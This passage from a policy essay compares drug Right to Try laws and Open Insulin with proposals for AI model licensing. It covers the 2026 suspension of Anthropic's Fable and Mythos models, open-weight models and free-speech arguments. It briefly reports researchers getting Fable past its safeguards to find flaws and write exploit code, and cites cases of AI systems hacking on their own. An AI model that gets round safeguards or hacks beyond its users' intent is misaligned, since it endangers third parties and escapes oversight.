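Singer is probably right that the FDA influences companies even when it has no formal role in a request, as Bateman-House's remark about "cowboys" suggests. But taking away its power over approval would not give a small company more of a scarce drug or stop injured patients from suing. It would let companies charge full price, which might persuade more of them to supply patients, but it could also give them less reason to run the trials that show whether a drug works. We can't judge from the record of the 2018 Act which effect would outweigh the other,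 because Congress never tried Singer's proposal.

### Indirect benefits

Singer and Bateman-House agree that the campaign made more people aware of expanded access. Singer also credits Right to Try with forcing the FDA to simplify its application. The timing fits, since the shorter form appeared in 2016, two years after the first state laws, and in 2017 the agency began allowing a single ethics board member to review a request. But both changes came before the federal Act, so the credit would belong to the campaign and the state laws.

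Applications have also increased. The FDA received about 1,200 single-patient requests a year in fiscal years 2010 to 2015 (7,176 in total) and 2,288 in 2023. If the campaign caused even part of that rise, it probably helped more patients this way than through the Act itself. The increase is also some evidence that paperwork used to deter doctors from applying. But other things changed over those years, including the drugs under development, and nobody has separated their effects. These patients got their drugs with the FDA's permission, through the system that Right to Try was meant to bypass.

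### Open Insulin

Open Insulin began in 2015 at Counter Culture Labs, a community biology lab in Oakland, California, with just over $16,000 in crowdfunding. The Open Insulin Foundation now has about two dozen active volunteers and partner groups in Baltimore and France. It wants people with diabetes to own the organisations that make their insulin, and it plans to publish its engineered microbes and methods so that others can use them.

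The Oakland group is trying to make glargine, a long-acting insulin. The volunteers have altered a yeast to produce the protein when fed methanol. Haddad reports in *Recent insulin glargine results from Counter Culture Labs* that three batches from 2024 and 2025 tested positive for glargine. The most promising came from a bioreactor, a controlled growing tank better suited to large quantities than laboratory flasks. But the test detected glargine in that batch only after the volunteers had concentrated the sample.

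The group is a long way from having a medicine. Haddad concedes that production is "not consistent", and another bioreactor run failed in July 2024. The yeast releases glargine as a single chain, but the commercial product has two, so the protein needs further processing. The volunteers would then have to purify it and show that each batch was sterile and the right strength, since too much insulin can kill. Haddad reports no use in patients.

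Open Insulin has therefore not yet got any patients past the FDA. The agency does not appear to have stopped the volunteers, who have spent a decade on the more basic problem of making the protein reliably. The families who built automated insulin systems had an easier task because they could buy the insulin. If Open Insulin or a partner produces a usable version, it could apply to have the product approved as a biosimilar, a close copy of a biological medicine that the FDA has already approved.

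Meanwhile, people with diabetes have gained another source of cheaper glargine. Civica, a non-profit drug company working with California's CalRx programme for affordable medicines, began selling a low-priced version in January 2026. Civica shares Open Insulin's aim of making insulin affordable, but it got glargine to patients without having to evade the FDA.

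## Would an AI licence be evaded in the same way?

Large American developers would probably obey an AI licence. In the summer of 2026, two of them held back models at the government's direction or request, even though no licensing law existed. A licence would have much less effect on models that people have already downloaded.

### What permission do developers need?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. Kevin Hassett raised the possibility in May, speaking of releasing models once they had been proven safe "just like an FDA drug". The White House planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it over fears for American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The version President Trump signed on June 2 cut the proposed review period from 90 days to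 30.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said "There will not be an FDA for AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

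Congress may still create an AI licence. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare it with the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies release models without prior approval but allow the government to block dangerous ones. None of the three proposals has become law.

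For now the government relies on voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six companies signed them at the White House on September 29. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### The Fable episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the executive order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of cybersecurity partners.

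On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials feared hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards, and that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It said it would comply but disagreed that such a narrow weakness justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

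The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if the tests were sound, the order removed an American model while a Chinese model that could find the same flaws remained available.

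The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He could reimpose the controls if it failed.

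Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, argued in public and negotiated, which is not what Thierer's prediction would suggest. Security experts signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. The Right to Try campaign used the same methods.

OpenAI was just as cooperative. At the government's request it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on June 26, and it got clearance for a broad launch in July.

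The episode is still a weak test, because the controls lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic expected to have them lifted. A company facing a permanent ban would have more reason to move abroad. Foreign customers may also look for other suppliers. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. European customers who switched to European models wouldn't be breaking any rule, but Thierer could fairly count the switch as innovation arbitrage.

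### Was it licensing in disguise?

Londoño called the result a "licensing system in disguise", because companies that decline the voluntary tests can expect the government to retaliate. The Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion from the political left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It notes that the administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but did not publish it, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

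They are right that two leading companies could not, in practice, release their newest models widely without the government's agreement. But Londoño's claim about retaliation goes beyond the evidence, since Anthropic had not refused to be tested. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards.

Secrecy also makes evasion hard to define, because a developer can't tell whether it is breaking an unpublished rule. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. A group of senators made a similar request in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

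### What could a rule reach?

Fable was easy to withdraw because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be harder to withdraw because Moonshot, which released it in October 2026, made its weights public on November 4. By December it led the open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

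Thierer's six options for controlling 3D-printed limbs give very different results for the two kinds of model:

| Option | Frontier model on its maker's servers | Open-weight model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the machines | Effective, because training and serving the model take many specialized chips in large data centres | Can limit large-scale use, but not use on hardware people already own |
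| Restrict the inputs | Possible, through data-centre power or rules on training data | Too late, because training is finished |
| Ban the blueprint (the weights) | Rarely needed, because the company keeps the weights private | Can stop American sites from offering copies, but cannot recall copies already made |
| Ban or fine companies | Effective, because there are few developers and officials know who they are | Reaches American firms that host or use the model, but not a developer with no American business |
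| Ban sales | Effective, because the company can close its customers' accounts | Reaches paid American services, but not free copies |
| Require a licence | Can hold back the release | Can cover American hosts and future versions, but comes too late for this release |

His answers for plastic hands barely apply to the hosted model. They apply much better to the downloaded one, but a rule would still have some effect there, because the best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer. Many people therefore use them through hosting companies, which regulators can find.

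Chips are the most promising place to apply a rule, but some get past the controls. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. If the allegations are true, the case fits Thierer's prediction better than anything Anthropic did, though it concerns a trading company rather than hobbyists or patients.

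Developers can also make a model safer before they publish it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model was still much better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33%. An American licensing agency could demand stronger measures from American developers, but Moonshot answers to the Chinese government.

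### Where drug-style approval fits badly

A licence could also fail because it was the wrong kind of rule. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as a system in which the government requires a minimum of testing and makes permission depend at least partly on the results. They find that it fits frontier AI poorly in four ways.

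The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule in a particular dose, but developers and users keep changing AI models and connecting them to other software. Fable and Mythos, for example, were one model with two sets of safeguards. An agency would have to decide whether to approve the model, the safeguards or each combination.

The possible harms of AI are also much less certain than those of drugs. Researchers can measure known outcomes such as death or tumour growth in a drug trial and estimate their probabilities, but nobody can yet do this for the worst harms people fear from AI. Even for the narrower problem of getting round safeguards, Anthropic found no agreed scale of severity and began drafting one with other companies after the Fable episode.

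Carpenter and Ezell's other two points are that AI risks may spread from one system or user to others, and that many parties share responsibility for a model. One company may train it, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service, so approving the first company's work would not settle whether the service was safe.

They expect better tests and experience with lighter regulation to solve some of these problems, and they do not conclude that approval is hopeless. Their argument is separate from Thierer's, because a badly designed licence could fail even if every developer obeyed it.

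### Harm to other people

A dying patient who takes an investigational drug mostly risks their own life. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers endangers other people who have not consented to the risk. A model can also do damage that its user never intended. The Center for American Progress points to several recent cases of AI systems hacking on their own. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for such unintended actions.

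This weakens Thierer's moral defence more than his prediction, because the freedom he defends stops at harm to others.

His supporters have two good replies. The first is that most uses of AI harm nobody, and the law can punish people who commit crimes with it. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases. The second is that withholding a model can also hurt third parties, because security staff find and repair flaws using the same abilities that attackers use. But prosecution is little help after a catastrophe, or when the attacker is out of reach. And for each model, someone has to weigh the benefit to defenders against the benefit to attackers, which is unnecessary for a printed hand.

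### The cost of training

Open Insulin started with about $16,000, but training a frontier model costs far more. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. One chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to reach the Act's threshold, and 10,000 chips would need over nine months. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million.

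No community laboratory could do this, so the people who most resemble Thierer's hobbyists would not need a licence under such a rule. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, does not cover developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A volunteer working below these limits would therefore not be evading either rule.

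However, once a company has published a model's weights, other people can use and adapt them for far less than it cost to train the model. Smaller training runs may also produce dangerous abilities as methods improve. Congress could respond by lowering the licensing threshold, but the licence would then cover more people with less to lose, which would make evasion more likely.

### Staying on good terms with the regulator

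Like the drug companies that avoid antagonising the FDA, Anthropic had reasons to cooperate with the government. It relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Investors would worry about a company whose main product the government might switch off.

This makes AI companies look more like drug companies than like the volunteers who print prosthetic hands. A licence would probably strengthen the effect, because a company would have to return to the same agency with each new model.

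Dependence does not make companies do everything officials want. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department then designated it a "supply-chain risk". According to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company resisted requests and contract terms but obeyed a legal order. Moonshot has less reason to care what American officials think, and someone who already has a copy of its model may have no reason to care.

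### Are model weights speech?

Thierer argued that banning the blueprints for a 3D-printed prosthetic hand would violate the First Amendment. If the same were true of model weights, a developer who published them without a licence would be exercising a constitutional right.

The best precedent for this view also involved export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, but federal rules required a licence. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects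 source code.

The government can still regulate code that is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court held that the law could restrict the program because of what the program did when someone ran it.

Model weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code is. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people do not normally use weights to communicate. Weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read them like a program. Supporters of protection can reply that researchers publish weights to share their findings, and that other researchers study them.

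Rozenshtein has the better argument when a rule targets a dangerous ability, such as hacking. The case for protection would be much stronger if officials approved models based on the opinions in their output. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to those opinions as a condition of release.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has written a version of this argument into state law. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, treats restrictions on computing as a threat to property and free expression. State and local government may restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts use a similar test for laws that limit fundamental rights. The Act also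 requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to draw up a risk management policy.

Montana's Act is the closest counterpart to a state Right to Try law, and it has the same weakness, because Montana cannot excuse a developer from a federal licence. The words "lawful purposes" limit the Act further, since releasing a model without a federally required licence would not be lawful. The early Right to Try laws also tried to open a route around an existing federal ban, whereas Montana's Act mainly restrains the state's own officials.

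Supporters have tried to spread the idea in the same way. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted its own version, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed similar measures. California and New York have instead passed safety laws for frontier developers, so Congress is hearing from states that want more regulation as well as states that want less. A September draft of a Senate bill would have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
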